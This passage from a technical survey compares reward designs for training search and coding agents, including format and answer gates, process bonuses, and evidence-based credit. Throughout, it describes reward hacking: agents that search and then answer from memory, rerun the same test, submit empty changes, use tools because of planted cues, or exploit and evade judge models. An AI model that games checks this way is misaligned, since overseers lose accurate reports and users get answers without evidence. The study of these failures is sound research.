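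Some easy rewards don't need a gate. In a coding experiment, Liu and colleagues gated the length reward but added an ungated reward for code that runs without errors, which even a useless program can earn. With GRPO, the share of programs with errors fell from 14.1% to 3.9% on CodeContests, a set of competition problems. The share of tests passed rose on three of the four benchmarks, so the model did not start writing trivial programs to earn the reward. With GDPO, however, that share fell on all four, by 0.2 to 3.3 points.

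### A bonus for well-judged searches

An outcome gate can also reward finer details of the process. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *HiPRAG*, train search agents to search when they need to and only then. Earlier methods penalised every search, which can teach an agent to stop searching even when it lacks the facts. HiPRAG instead gives a bonus for good decisions, and only to rollouts with a correct answer and a valid format:

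R = 0.8 × A + 0.2 × F + 0.4 × A × F × (good steps / all steps)

*A* is 1 if the answer is correct, and *F* is 1 if the format is valid. A rollout with a correct answer and a valid format earns between 1 and 1.4, depending on its steps. A rollout with a wrong answer earns at most 0.2, however well the agent searched.

The program judges a search by giving the agent's query to the model without any search results. If the model gives the same answer that the agent took from the search, the search was unnecessary. For a step without a search, another language model checks whether the content is correct. If it isn't, the agent should have searched. On the Curious question, the agent's third query, about where McComb is, would probably count as unnecessary, which would reduce the agent's bonus from 0.4 to about 0.27.

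The table shows two of the six comparisons between agents with and without the bonus. The last two columns give the share of searches that were unnecessary and the share of non-search steps where the agent should have searched.

| Model and training | Accuracy | Unnecessary searches | Missed searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters (PPO), no bonus | 59.3% | 6.1% | 47.5% |
| 3 billion parameters (PPO), bonus | 64.1% | 4.9% | 38.1% |
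| 7 billion parameters (GRPO), no bonus | 61.2% | 5.2% | 43.3% |
| 7 billion parameters (GRPO), bonus | 67.2% | 2.3% | 32.6% |

PPO is an older training method that estimates how good each situation is instead of comparing rollouts within a group. Accuracy rose in all six comparisons, by 4.8 to 11.2 points. According to the paper's abstract, unnecessary searches fell from over 27% to 2.3%, but the higher figure comes from earlier work. Compared with the same model trained without the bonus, they fell from 5.2% to 2.3%.

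Accuracy depended on the size of the bonus. For the smaller model, a maximum bonus of 0.2 gave 59.6% accuracy, hardly better than no bonus, and 0.6 gave 62.5%. Wu and colleagues suggest that too large a bonus makes the agent prefer short, cautious plans, because training then concentrates on small differences between rollouts that are already correct.

The results also depended on what the bonus measured. When it counted only unnecessary searches, accuracy fell to 58.8% and missed searches rose to 52.7%. The agent had learned to search too little, even though it could earn the bonus only with a correct answer. An outcome gate stops an agent from collecting process rewards when it fails, but it can't correct a process reward that encourages the wrong behavior.

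None of these runs gave the bonus for wrong answers, so they are evidence that the bonus helps but don't show whether the gate does. The gate is also only as strict as the answer check. HiPRAG accepts any answer that contains the reference answer, so "Houston, or perhaps McComb, Mississippi" would pass. And because the bonus depends on the ratio of good steps to total steps, an agent could raise it by adding obvious but true steps. Adding three such steps to a rollout with two good steps out of three would raise the ratio from 2/3 to 5/6.

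### Chains that use both directions

Some designers use a structure gate and an outcome gate together. Gong, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Guided by Trajectories*, train an agent that can search and run code, with a reward that checks the format, then the answer, then the quality of the whole rollout:

| Format | Answer | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid | Not checked | −1 |
| Valid | F1 is 0 | 0 |
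| Valid | F1 is above 0 | F1 + α × quality |

The weight α sets how much the quality reward counts. A response can earn the answer reward only if its format is valid (a structure gate), and the quality reward only if its answer is correct (an outcome gate). As in Logic-RL, a wrong answer in a valid format still scores higher than a response in an invalid format.

Gong and colleagues say that only correct answers receive the quality reward, but their formula makes the full reward available to any answer that overlaps with the reference answer. "Jackson, Mississippi" shares a word with "McComb, Mississippi", so it has an F1 of 0.5 and can receive the whole quality reward. For the same answer, Verma's gate would reduce the process terms to 31% of their value.

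A separate model scores the quality. Gong and colleagues collected rollouts with wrong answers or poor quality, had a language model repair them, and trained the scoring model to prefer the repaired versions. They judged quality by the answer, the length, the amount of repetition and the absence of words such as "maybe" and "perhaps". None of these criteria shows whether the agent relied on what its tools returned, so a short, confident guess might score well.

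The evidence that the quality reward improves scores is weak. Removing it lowered the average score on four benchmarks from 34.95 to 28.97, but most of the difference comes from AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems. The agent solved seven with the quality reward and one without. On the other three benchmarks, the average difference was about 1.3 points. The scores without the quality reward are also identical to those of a baseline that, according to the paper, leaves out the repaired rollouts too, so the comparison may have removed both.

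### The lucky guess

The main objection to an outcome gate is that it still rewards a lucky guess. In the four-rollout example, it even reinforced the guess more strongly than the additive reward did. Verma and Gong and colleagues both object that a sound rollout and an accidental success earn the same answer reward, but their gates don't change the answer reward for the accidental success.

How much this objection matters depends on the task. It matters little for Sun and colleagues' gate, because an agent is unlikely to guess a repair that passes a set of tests. It matters much more for trivia questions, which models can often answer from memory or by guessing. HiPRAG even treats a correct answer from memory as ideal. An agent that wrote "McComb, Mississippi" without searching would receive the full 1.4, because HiPRAG checks only whether that step is true. This makes sense if the aim is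 to avoid unnecessary searches, but not if the reader needs evidence.

Adding a tool requirement to the bonus doesn't necessarily help, as the DeepEyes agent showed when it answered first and used its tools afterwards.

A larger process reward can help, however. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and good process earns a further *w*, but only if the answer is correct. Training discourages a lucky guess if its reward of 1 is below the group's average, which happens when

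w > wrong rollouts / soundly correct rollouts

In the four-rollout example, two rollouts are wrong and one is soundly correct, so *w* has to be more than 2. A large weight is safer with an outcome gate than in an additive reward, because a wrong answer gets no reward at any weight. With the additive reward, any weight above 1 made training reinforce the failed search in that group.

Li, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *StructReward*, use a weight of roughly this size to train models that reason about images step by step:

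R = 0.10 × F + 0.25 × A + 0.75 × A × S × (1 + 0.15 × C)

*F* and *A* again stand for a valid format and a correct answer. *S* is the share of steps whose results match a checked solution to the same problem, and *C* is 1 if the last step agrees with the final answer. A correct answer gets a reward of about 1.21 if all its steps match and at most 0.35 if none do. If a group of four rollouts contains one of each and two wrong but well-formatted answers, the average reward is 0.44, so training makes the correct answer with no matching steps less likely.

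This protection weakens on hard problems, where sound solutions are rare. Li and colleagues sample eight responses to each problem. If one is sound, one is lucky and six are wrong, the average reward falls to 0.27 and training reinforces the lucky answer. If none is sound, no weight on the process can help. The method also needs a checked solution for every problem and, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, gives less credit to a valid solution that uses a different approach.

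A chain can avoid this dependence on the rest of the group. Gong and colleagues check the format before they score the answer, and a designer could require a completed search at the same point. A guess made without searching would then earn nothing, whether the question was easy or hard, and a failed search would earn no process reward. To catch agents that search only to pass the check, the quality score at the end of the chain also has to measure whether the answer depends on what the agent found.

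## The case for training without a gate

If the answer reward depends on a chain of checks on a rollout's format, searches and quality, the designer has to get all three conditions right, and the agent may learn to exploit any of them. Some researchers prefer to train without such conditions, expecting that the task itself will force the agent to take the required steps or that the agent will learn them from the answer reward alone. Another alternative is to keep a reward for the process but score each tool call separately, so that one bad call reduces the agent's reward without eliminating it.

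### Letting the task enforce the format

*InftyThink+* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) trains models to solve long maths problems in rounds. In each round, the model reasons and then writes a short summary between two markers. A program extracts the summary and starts the next round, in which the model sees only the problem and the summary. The rollout ends when the model writes a conclusion instead of a summary, or after five rounds.

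The model gets no separate reward for using this format. If it leaves out a marker, the program can't find the summary, so the next round never starts and the rollout usually ends without an answer. Yan and colleagues consider a format reward largely redundant because the answer reward already depends on the format. They also warn that a format reward could encourage "superficial template matching" at the expense of better reasoning, but they didn't train a model with a format reward to test this.

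The program checks only that a summary exists, but a model that writes a careless one loses most of what it worked out in the previous round, because it can't look back at its earlier reasoning. An agent that remembers the answer can ignore its search results without a similar loss.

The models seem to have learned to write useful summaries, even though training rewarded only correct answers. Yan and colleagues replaced a model's own summaries with ones written by a different model. Before reinforcement learning, the replacements raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME problems from 29.5% to 32.4%. After reinforcement learning, they lowered it from 50.9% to 48.4%, so the model now worked better from its own summaries.

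A supporter of gates would reply that the program reading the summaries is itself a gate. It stops a rollout with a broken format from earning the answer reward, much as Wu and colleagues' product of format and F1 does. But here the task also gives the model an incentive to do the step well.

Moving the gate into the task doesn't help a model that can't yet produce the format. Yan and colleagues avoid this problem by first training the model to imitate worked solutions that they split into rounds and added summaries to. They argue that reinforcement learning would be unstable without this preparation. However, their supporting experiment uses ordinary single-round reasoning, so it doesn't show whether the answer reward alone could have taught the format.

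Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols*, ran into the problem with search agents. One of them, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that hadn't been trained to follow instructions, couldn't reliably write its searches in JSON, a strict data format. They tried three ways of applying the format, and training failed completely. When the model used simple markers around the query instead, it learned to search and answered 45.5% of test questions correctly.

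*InftyThink+* also uses a gate of its own. To save computing time, Yan and colleagues can add a reward for finishing in fewer rounds:

R = correct × (1 − ((n − 1) / 5)²)

Here *n* is the number of rounds, and *correct* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A correct answer earns 1 after one round, 0.84 after three and 0.36 after five, while a wrong answer earns nothing regardless of the number of rounds. This reward is gated on the outcome, so they object to rewarding form, not to gates in general.

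With this reward, the smaller model used about 10,700 tokens per problem instead of 20,000, and its average accuracy fell from 54.0% to 50.6%. When the reward instead fell linearly, to 0.8 after two rounds and 0.6 after three, accuracy collapsed late in training because the model stopped reasoning too early.

Most search tasks don't enforce their steps, so designers who leave out the gate must rely on the answer reward to make searching worthwhile.

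### Relying on the answer reward

DeepSeek made an early case for simple rewards in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero on maths, coding and logic problems with two rewards, one for a correct answer and one for putting the reasoning between markers. It added them with equal weight, so a correct answer kept its reward even if the markers were missing. The maths reward still contained a small gate, because the model had to put its answer in a specified place, such as a box, so that a program could check it.

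DeepSeek put no other constraints on the reasoning, because it suspected that human-defined patterns would limit what the model could discover. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME problems rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The model also began to write longer solutions and to check and revise its work, although it received no extra reward for doing so.

Maths competitions are well suited to training without a gate. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a blind guess succeeds far less often than on trivia questions. However, the answer reward failed to teach qualities that the answer check couldn't detect. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For the next model, DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the intended language, even though this slightly lowered performance.

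Jin and colleagues applied the simple approach to search in 2025 by giving Search-R1 no reward for retrieval. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* reports that a follow-up study by some of the same researchers found only limited gains from intermediate retrieval rewards. Two studies from 2026 tested this under more controlled conditions and reached different conclusions.

### Four ways of assigning credit

In May 2026, Zhao and colleagues compared Search-R1's answer reward with three methods that give more detailed credit to individual steps:

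- GiGPO compares steps that different rollouts took from similar situations.
- Tree-GRPO starts several continuations from the same point in a rollout and compares how they end.
- IGPO rewards each search according to how much it raises the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer.

All the methods used the same 9,000 training questions, search corpus, limit of four search turns, batch size and basic GRPO objective. Each method had its own learning rate, adjusted to prevent training from collapsing. The answer rewards also differed, with Search-R1 using exact match and IGPO using F1. The table gives the percentage of exact matches on 4,125 test questions, averaged over four attempts.

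| Model and search format | Search-R1 | GiGPO | IGPO | Tree-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, JSON | 49.49 | 47.23 | 49.12 | 44.63 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, JSON | 45.20 | 44.58 | 33.77 | 41.81 |
| Qwen3-8B, markers | 42.40 | 45.44 | 42.87 | 44.87 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, markers | 39.60 | 41.21 | 38.13 | 41.26 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base, markers | 45.52 | 43.54 | 29.70 | 40.53 |

Search-R1 has the highest average in three of the five settings, but its lead over IGPO in the first row is only about 15 questions out of 4,125. With the same model and a different search format, it came last. Small changes in training can also change the ranking. In the fourth row, Search-R1 is third, but increasing the batch size from 32 to 64 raised its score to 44.9% and put it first. The results support Zhao and colleagues' conclusion that detailed credit doesn't consistently beat the answer reward, but they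 don't show that the answer reward is the best choice.

These results are also weak evidence against gates, because Zhao and colleagues didn't compare a gated method with an ungated one. GiGPO and Tree-GRPO only redistribute credit for the final answer. IGPO adds a process reward, but gives it even when the answer is wrong. In those cases the process reward dominates, and Zhao and colleagues think this pushed the agent to search too much. In the first row, the IGPO agent averaged three searches per question, compared with 1.7 for the Search-R1 agent. An outcome gate would have removed the process reward from rollouts with wrong answers.

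Zhao and colleagues also examined what the agents had learned about searching. They took rollouts on 2,000 other questions, gave the untrained model the same search history at each step, and had it generate the next query. The Search-R1 agent's queries found 37% of the needed documents, compared with 42% for the untrained model, but only 4% of the documents it retrieved were repeats, compared with 8% for the untrained model. The answer reward had taught the agent to retrieve new documents more often, but not to write better queries. GiGPO improved the queries, raising the share of needed documents they found from 40% to 50%, but its agent stopped searching sooner.

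### What average accuracy can hide

Supporters of gates could object that average accuracy doesn't show how the agent got its answers. Zhao and colleagues found a case where this mattered. The copy of Wikipedia that many researchers use to train search agents lacked evidence for 3,321 of the 9,000 training questions. The agent couldn't look up this evidence, so it should have failed these questions and learned nothing from them.

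The agent trained with the answer reward got 1,697 of these questions right at least once. On 831 of them, every attempt succeeded, so GRPO made no update. On the other 866, nearly 10% of the training set, only some attempts succeeded, and training reinforced those attempts, which were probably guesses from memory. The other three methods had the same problem on 698 to 890 questions each.

Adding the missing documents before training raised the Search-R1 agent's score from 43.7% to 49.5%, though much of this gain could come from having more questions that searching can answer. When Zhao and colleagues instead removed the unanswerable questions, the score still rose to about 46%, even with a third fewer training questions. All four methods improved in the same way, which suggests that rewarding the guesses had done harm.

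A simple structure gate might not have prevented this. The Search-R1 agent trained on the incomplete corpus still averaged more than two searches per question in tests, so many of its lucky guesses during training probably came after a search. Zhao and colleagues responded by repairing the corpus, but an agent can still answer from memory when the evidence is available.

Their answer reward was also partly gated by format. A correct answer earned 1 if the format was right, 0.25 if the rollout contained too many answer markers, and 0 if the format was wrong in any other way. They therefore compared a lightly gated answer reward with more elaborate ways of giving credit.

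### Giving credit for evidence

*Beyond Outcome Rewards*, from October 2026, makes a stronger case for rewarding retrieval. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 14,000 questions. They changed only what earned retrieval credit and which part of the rollout received it, and kept the questions, corpus, retriever, answer reward and training budget the same.

Each question combines smaller ones, with a record of which passages answer each part. One question asks for the dynasty of the father of the monarch who ruled Burma from 1171 to 1174. The agent has to identify the monarch, then the father, and then the dynasty. In one rollout, it found passages for the monarch and the dynasty but none linking the monarch to his father.

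A measure called coverage gives this rollout two thirds of the retrieval credit. A stricter version gives it one third because it gates process credit, counting a passage only after the agent has found the passages it depends on. A third measure checks only whether the final answer appears in the retrieved text.

The researchers either added the credit to the reward for the whole rollout or gave it to the query that earned it. Training on answers alone gave an average F1 of 51.25 on 3,197 test questions, and all six combinations of measure and method scored higher. The table shows the results for the two versions of coverage.

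| Retrieval credit | Added to the rollout's reward | Given to the query |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 52.64 | 54.34 |
| Coverage with prerequisites | 52.82 | 52.96 |

The gate made almost no difference when credit went to the whole rollout, but it lowered the score by 1.4 points when credit went to individual queries, probably because the gate can credit the wrong query. If the agent finds the dynasty first and the father later, the query that found the father receives credit for both, and the query that found the dynasty receives none. This mistake doesn't affect the total credit for the rollout once the agent has found everything.

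In another test that supports this explanation, the researchers shuffled the coverage credit among different rollouts' queries at the same step, and the score fell from 54.34 to 52.22. A designer who uses a chain of prerequisites should therefore take care when giving credit to individual steps.

These results are evidence against relying on the answer reward alone, but they also show that an ungated process reward can work. The agent earns credit for coverage whether its final answer is right or wrong. Only new evidence counts, so the agent can't earn more by repeating itself, as it could with a bonus for any search.

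The two studies may disagree because *Beyond Outcome Rewards* used information about which passages the agent needed, whereas the methods in Zhao and colleagues' comparison had to estimate which steps helped. This can't be the whole explanation, because the measure that only looks for the final answer in the retrieved text needs no information about individual passages and also did well, scoring 53.5 when the credit went to individual queries. The gains may also be slightly overstated, because the same benchmarks guided decisions during development.

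An outcome gate might have kept much of the benefit of coverage credit. When the researchers gave this credit only on questions where the rollouts' answer scores differed, the overall score fell by just 0.3 points. When they gave it only on questions where the answer scores were tied, the overall score fell by 2.3 points. The credit was therefore useful mainly on questions where the answer reward already provided a training signal. However, an outcome gate is stricter than limiting credit to those questions, because it also withholds credit from the failed rollouts on them.

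On 1,200 separate questions in the study, the agent trained with coverage credit for its queries retrieved an average of 32.0% of the needed evidence, compared with 27.5% for the agent trained only on answers. When the two had found the same share of the evidence, their answers were about equally good. The credit helped the agent find more evidence but apparently didn't help it use that evidence better.

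On 616 of the 1,200 questions, the answer-only agent did not find complete evidence for any of the parts. Some of its correct answers on those questions may have come from other passages and others from memory.

### Judging each tool call

A gate that requires a search assumes that every question needs one. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, study agents that search when the task gives them no reason to. They argue that the answer reward can't correct this, because an agent can search needlessly and still answer correctly. They want training to directly evaluate the decision to use a tool.

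To show how the problem arises, they trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 500 factual questions, which usually call for a web search, and 500 maths problems, which usually call for running code. They planted a cue in every factual question. The cue was a label resembling an entry in a web index in one run, a tag reading "reference" in another, and an instruction to put the final answer between two markers in a third. None of these cues affected whether a question needed a search.

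The agent learned to search when it saw the web-index label. When the researchers gave it maths problems after training, its search rate on GSM8K's simple word problems was 40.1% with the label and 0.9% without it. On DeepMath, a harder set, the rates were 22.6% and 2.7%.

Programming cues, such as a Python notebook header, had little effect when Yang and colleagues planted them in the maths problems. They think this is because the agent never got much better at maths during training, while its accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%. Planting the programming cues in the factual questions instead raised the search rate on maths problems by at most 3.5 points. The strongest shortcuts therefore appeared when the agent had learned to use a tool well and the cue suggested that tool.

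They also varied how reliably the answer-marker cue predicted a search task. The table shows how many percentage points the cue added to the search rate on maths problems.

| Training examples with the cue that called for a search | DeepMath | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 21.7 | 9.5 |
| 90% | 12.1 | 9.0 |
| 80% | 11.7 | 8.4 |
| 70% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 60% | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| 50% | 2.1 | 0.7 |

The shortcut largely disappeared somewhere between 80% and 70%. The exact threshold is uncertain because only one cue was tested at these levels, with one training run at each. This cue matters in practice because many search agents have to put their answers between markers. A designer who trains an agent on several kinds of task but requires the markers only for search questions could introduce the cue by accident. Mixing the formats across tasks would weaken the cue without changing the reward.

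Yang and colleagues instead changed the reward. During training, a small language model, GPT-5 Nano, judged whether the agent needed each tool call to answer the question. With *a* for the answer reward and *u* for the number of unnecessary calls, the total was

R = a − 0.5 × u

The judge gives a yes-or-no verdict on each call, and the penalty grows with every unnecessary call. A gate that set the reward to 0 after any unnecessary call would penalize one such call as much as five. The judge also doesn't have to give a fine-grained score, which Shu and colleagues found less reliable than yes-or-no verdicts.

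With the penalty, the search rate on maths problems fell to between 0% and 0.3%, with or without a cue. Accuracy on problems with a cue also rose. With the answer-marker cue, it went from 81.6% to 91.8% on GSM8K and from 48.8% to 55.2% on DeepMath.

The results are promising, but an agent that had stopped searching altogether would produce the same low search rates. With the penalty, Yang and colleagues report results only for maths, where the agent shouldn't search anyway, so they don't show whether it still searched on factual questions. The reward does little to discourage the agent from searching too little, because skipping a necessary search lowers the reward only if the answer is wrong. The penalty is also so large that two unnecessary calls cancel the reward for a correct answer, and a correct answer with three earns less than a wrong answer without any tool use.

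Another difficulty is that the judge counts a call as necessary only if a competent model couldn't answer correctly without the tool. On the Curious question, the judge might penalise the search because a competent model could recall where Britney Spears was born. This would teach the agent to answer from memory, which is the shortcut a structure gate is meant to prevent.

Supporters of gates can also reply that an agent may learn to mislead the judge. A gate that uses a language model has the same weakness, but one that only checks for a marker or a valid file doesn't. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that DeepSeek avoided learned reward models on reasoning tasks because it had seen models exploit them during large-scale training. DeepSeek did use them to make its later model more helpful and harmless, but only for the last 400 of 1,700 training steps, since longer use could lead to reward hacking.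 Yang and colleagues trained for only 30 steps, which gave their agents little time to learn what the judge would miss.

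## Whether gates remove shortcuts or move them

Supporters of structure gates expect an agent to start working out the answer once guessing alone earns no reward. Critics expect it to find the next easiest behavior that passes the check, such as running a pointless search and then making the same guess.

Whether a gate removes a shortcut or moves it depends on how hard the check is to pass without doing the work. The untrained agent from the earlier example gets 40% of questions right by guessing and 30% by searching. Under a structure gate, guessing still earns more, because the agent can send any query, ignore the results and then guess. This always passes the gate and earns 0.4 on average, while searching and using the results earns 0.3.

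A gate therefore removes a shortcut only if passing its check takes at least as much effort as doing the work. Effort here includes extra turns, failed attempts and the difficulty of learning the behaviour. An agent can pass a check that accepts any search with one tool call, but passing is much harder if the search must find a needed document, because the agent has to write a good query.

Even a simple check, such as whether the agent searched, can help a little. Once the agent has the search results, using them takes almost no extra work. On questions it can't answer from memory, rollouts that use the results will succeed more often, and training will reinforce them. But this doesn't always happen. Sun and colleagues' gate stopped their coding agent from running out of turns, but the agent learned to submit empty changes instead and still fixed only 0.2% of the bugs.

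### Reasoning that plays no part in the answer

*BOW* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proves two results about how a model can write out its reasoning and then ignore it. The paper studies models that reason before predicting the next word of a text, but much of the argument also applies to agents.

Suppose a model reads a question *q*, writes some reasoning *t* and then answers. The reward depends only on the answer. Let V(q, t) be the average reward after the model has written *t*. The part of the training update that shapes the reasoning is then

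average over t of V(q, t) × ∇ log π(t | q)

where π(t | q) is the probability of writing *t*, and ∇ log π(t | q) is the change to the model that would make *t* more likely. If the model already knows the answer and gives it whatever it has written, V is the same for every *t* and moves outside the average. What remains averages to exactly 0, because the probabilities of all possible reasoning add up to 1, so making some of it more likely makes the rest less likely. Training can go on improving the answers, but it no longer shapes the reasoning, which Shen and colleagues say can become a "decorative byproduct".

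Their other result concerns a scorer that measures how well the reasoning predicts the right answer. If the scorer is also given the original text, it can predict the answer from that text alone. A perfect scorer would then give good and bad reasoning the same score, so training would again have no signal for improving the reasoning.

Neither theorem includes a gate, but adding one to the first is simple. Let g(t) be 1 if the reasoning passes the check and 0 otherwise. For a model that ignores its reasoning, V(q, t) becomes g(t) × V(q), and the update becomes

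V(q) × ∇ (gate pass rate)

With the gate, training shapes the reasoning again, but only towards passing the check, whether or not the reasoning is relevant to the answer.

This shows that an agent can earn the full reward with irrelevant reasoning, but not that training will teach it to do so. It also applies less well to search, because search results can contain information that the model lacks. An agent that doesn't know where Britney Spears was born needs relevant search results to answer correctly. The risk is greatest on questions the model can already answer, where the search is also least necessary.

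Shen and colleagues' solution is to hide the original text from the scorer, a separate model that reads only the reasoning. The reward is the probability the scorer assigns to the true next word, so the reasoning has to contain whatever the scorer needs. But a new shortcut appeared, in which some of the reasoning shrank to a short list of candidate words or to the model's top answer in slightly longer prose. So they added a penalty for reasoning that moves the scorer's prediction too far from the one it would make from the original text.

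### Rerunning the same test

*Lean4AgenticRL* gives an example of a check on coding agents that was too easy to pass. The agent first writes a plan with several stages, such as reproducing a bug and verifying the repair. After each rollout, programs and a language model check whether each stage met its goals. A solved task earns 1 and a failed one −1. Each successful stage adds 0.5 if the task was solved and 0.2 if it wasn't, and each unsuccessful stage subtracts the same amount. This is a softened outcome gate, since good process counts for more when the result is right.

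Because an agent could pass for one that was trying repeated fixes by rerunning the same test, the researchers added six checks that a program applies to every step. The program flags:

- the third run of the same command in a row;
- a command that does nothing, such as a pause;
- a command that only prints fixed text;
- a script that only prints fixed text;
- a step before the last one that takes no action;
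- a command that the agent repeats within a stage without having changed anything.

A flagged step earns at most −1, even in a successful stage of a solved task, where it would otherwise earn 1.5. Passing the checks adds no reward.

The researchers trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model for 30 steps with and without these checks. It fixed 44.0% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified before training, 49.4% after training without the checks and 56.0% after training with them. Repeated commands became 66.8% more common than in the untrained model when it was trained without the checks, and almost disappeared when it was trained with them.

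The drop in repeated commands doesn't show whether the shortcut is gone, because the researchers counted repeats with the same checks that penalised them. An agent could alternate between two commands, or make a trivial edit before each rerun, and these checks might miss it. The number of bugs fixed is better evidence, because the benchmark's tests don't score the agent's behaviour. An agent that had only replaced one empty routine with another probably wouldn't have fixed 6.6 percentage points more bugs. Still, the comparison was short and used only one model.

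The researchers also had a stronger model, Claude Fable 5.1, review 5,912 of the stage verdicts used in training. It found errors in 4.84% of them, most often because the original judge had seen only part of a long rollout. If the agent had learned to fool the judge regularly, the error rate should have been higher, unless the same tricks also fooled the reviewer.

The checks also apply to only part of the training. When some but fewer than 75% of the attempts at a task succeed, the reward depends only on the outcome, so it neither penalizes nor rewards empty routines.

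### Searching first and answering from memory

*PathRouter* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a clear case of empty compliance by a search agent. Asked for the salary of the governor of the state where Kevin Sessums was born, the agent searched repeatedly, wrote that it could not find the salary, and then correctly answered "$122,160". None of the passages it had retrieved contained that figure. This rollout would pass any gate that only requires a search.

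To separate such answers from well-supported ones, Wang and colleagues compare the retrieved text with the passages known to contain the evidence. They measure the word overlap with each passage, average the results, and treat an average of at least 0.1 as enough evidence. They then multiply each rollout's advantage by a weight:

| | Enough evidence | Too little evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 1.0 | 0.5 |
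| Wrong answer | 0.3 | 1.0 |

These weights change the size of an advantage but not its sign. With the answer reward alone, the four rollouts on the Curious question have advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1. If both searches found the evidence, the weights change these to +1 for the search with a correct answer, +0.5 for the lucky guess, −0.3 for the search with a wrong answer and −1 for the wrong guess. Training still reinforces the lucky guess, but half as strongly as before.

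The reward also includes half the overlap score, a bonus of 0.2 for searching more than once before a correct answer, and several penalties, including one for stopping after a single search without enough evidence. The table shows how a model with 7 billion parameters performed when Wang and colleagues removed parts of this design. MuSiQue is a set of questions that take two to four steps to answer. "Unsupported words" is the share of words in the answer that appear in none of the retrieved passages.

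| Training | HotpotQA, F1 | HotpotQA, unsupported words | MuSiQue, F1 | MuSiQue, unsupported words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 70.1 | 16.5% | 54.3 | 40.0% |
| No weights on advantages | 66.8 | 19.5% | 51.2 | 44.0% |
| No reward for overlap | 69.5 | 20.5% | 53.6 | 44.1% |
| No bonus for searching again | 43.5 | 42.0% | 26.8 | 62.0% |

The method directly rewards overlap but not the share of supported words, so that share is the fairer test. The weights reduced the share of unsupported words by three to four percentage points, and two fifths of the words in the MuSiQue answers were still unsupported. Some of these may be harmless, such as a "yes" that follows from the evidence but doesn't appear in it. The bonus for searching again mattered far more, because without it the agent searched once and stopped.

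Extending one part of the method created a new shortcut. During training, a frozen copy of the model that can see the correct evidence guides the agent's reasoning and queries. When Wang and colleagues also let the copy guide the answers, unsupported words on MuSiQue rose from 40.0% to 46.2%. The agent was apparently learning to imitate answers without finding the evidence for them.

The overlap check also misses some of the behaviour it is meant to catch. In another example, an agent had to name the sculptor of a statue of the basketball player with the most finals MVP awards. It repeatedly searched for a statue of LeBron James, found nothing, and then named the sculptors of Michael Jordan's statue from memory. Wang and colleagues present this as an answer without evidence, but the answer's overlap was 0.109, so their threshold would count it as supported and reinforce it at full weight.

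Even their example of sound reasoning has a gap. Their agent was asked who directed a romantic comedy with Ludacris and a star of the series *7th Heaven*. It claimed that the actress Barret Swatek appeared alongside Ludacris, but none of the quoted passages supports this. The *7th Heaven* star in the film's cast list is Jessica Biel. The agent still named the right director, with a word overlap of 0.111. Word overlap can show that an agent retrieved relevant text, but not that it used the text properly.

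### Changing the evidence

In *Search-G1*, Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2026) test whether an agent's answers depend on the evidence. They take rollouts in which the agent searched and answered correctly, replace the fact that gives the answer, and check whether the agent's answer changes. If Spears's birthplace in the passage were changed from McComb to Tulsa, an agent that relied on the passage would answer "Tulsa", while one that still answered "McComb" would probably be using its memory.

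The table shows results on Natural Questions, a set of questions that people typed into Google. "Kept answer" is the share of these rollouts in which the agent gave the same answer after the change.

| Agent | 3B: correct | 3B: kept answer | 7B: correct | 7B: kept answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted to search, no training | 25.0% | 6.9% | 35.2% | 6.1% |
| Search-R1 | 35.2% | 4.9% | 41.7% | 4.6% |
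| IGPO | 41.4% | 5.6% | 48.0% | 5.0% |
| Search-G1 | 45.3% | 3.4% | 51.2% | 2.8% |

Search-G1 did best, but all the agents rarely kept their answers, including Search-R1. Search-R1 had no reward for using evidence, though this version did get a bonus for answering directly. At first sight, empty compliance seems uncommon on these questions.

But the replacement test only works when the agent has retrieved a fact to replace. The agent that answered "$122,160" never retrieved the salary, so the test would presumably exclude that case. When people checked the correct answers Search-G1 gave after searching, they judged 84.2% to be supported. About one in six was unsupported, a much higher share than the replacement test suggests. The human check is also more independent, because Cheng and colleagues chose their settings using the replacement test on separate validation questions, and their reward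 predicts the effect of deleting the retrieved text, which is a similar change.

The reward uses two small classifiers that read the model's internal activations. One estimates *k*, the chance that the model could answer without searching, and the other estimates *d*, the chance that deleting the retrieved text would change its answer. For a correct answer, the reward is

1 + λ × d × (1 − k) − c after a search

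1 + α × k without a search

where λ and α are weights, and *c* is a small charge for searching more than once. Every wrong answer earns less than every correct one, so this is an outcome gate with a second gate inside it. The agent gets credit for relying on evidence only to the extent that it needed the evidence.

This weakens the incentive to fake a search. If the agent already knows where Spears was born, it does better to answer directly than to send a query and ignore the results. The rule suits a designer who wants accurate answers with few searches, but not one who wants evidence for every answer.

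Cheng and colleagues tested the reward on 2WikiMultiHopQA, another set of multi-step questions. They used a score that is high when answers given after a search respond to changed evidence and correct direct answers stay the same. The smaller model scored 0.97 with the full reward and 0.80 without the term that rewards reliance on evidence.

The classifiers go out of date as the agent changes, so Cheng and colleagues retrain them every 25 updates. They measured how often a classifier gave a higher score to an answer that depended on the evidence than to one that didn't, where chance is 50%. At checkpoint 150, a classifier they had not retrained scored 59% for the smaller model, compared with 88% for a retrained one. The agent may have learned to evade the old classifier, or its activations may have drifted. Either way, a gate using the old classifier would by then have barely distinguished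 the two kinds of answer.

### Penalising or discarding flagged attempts

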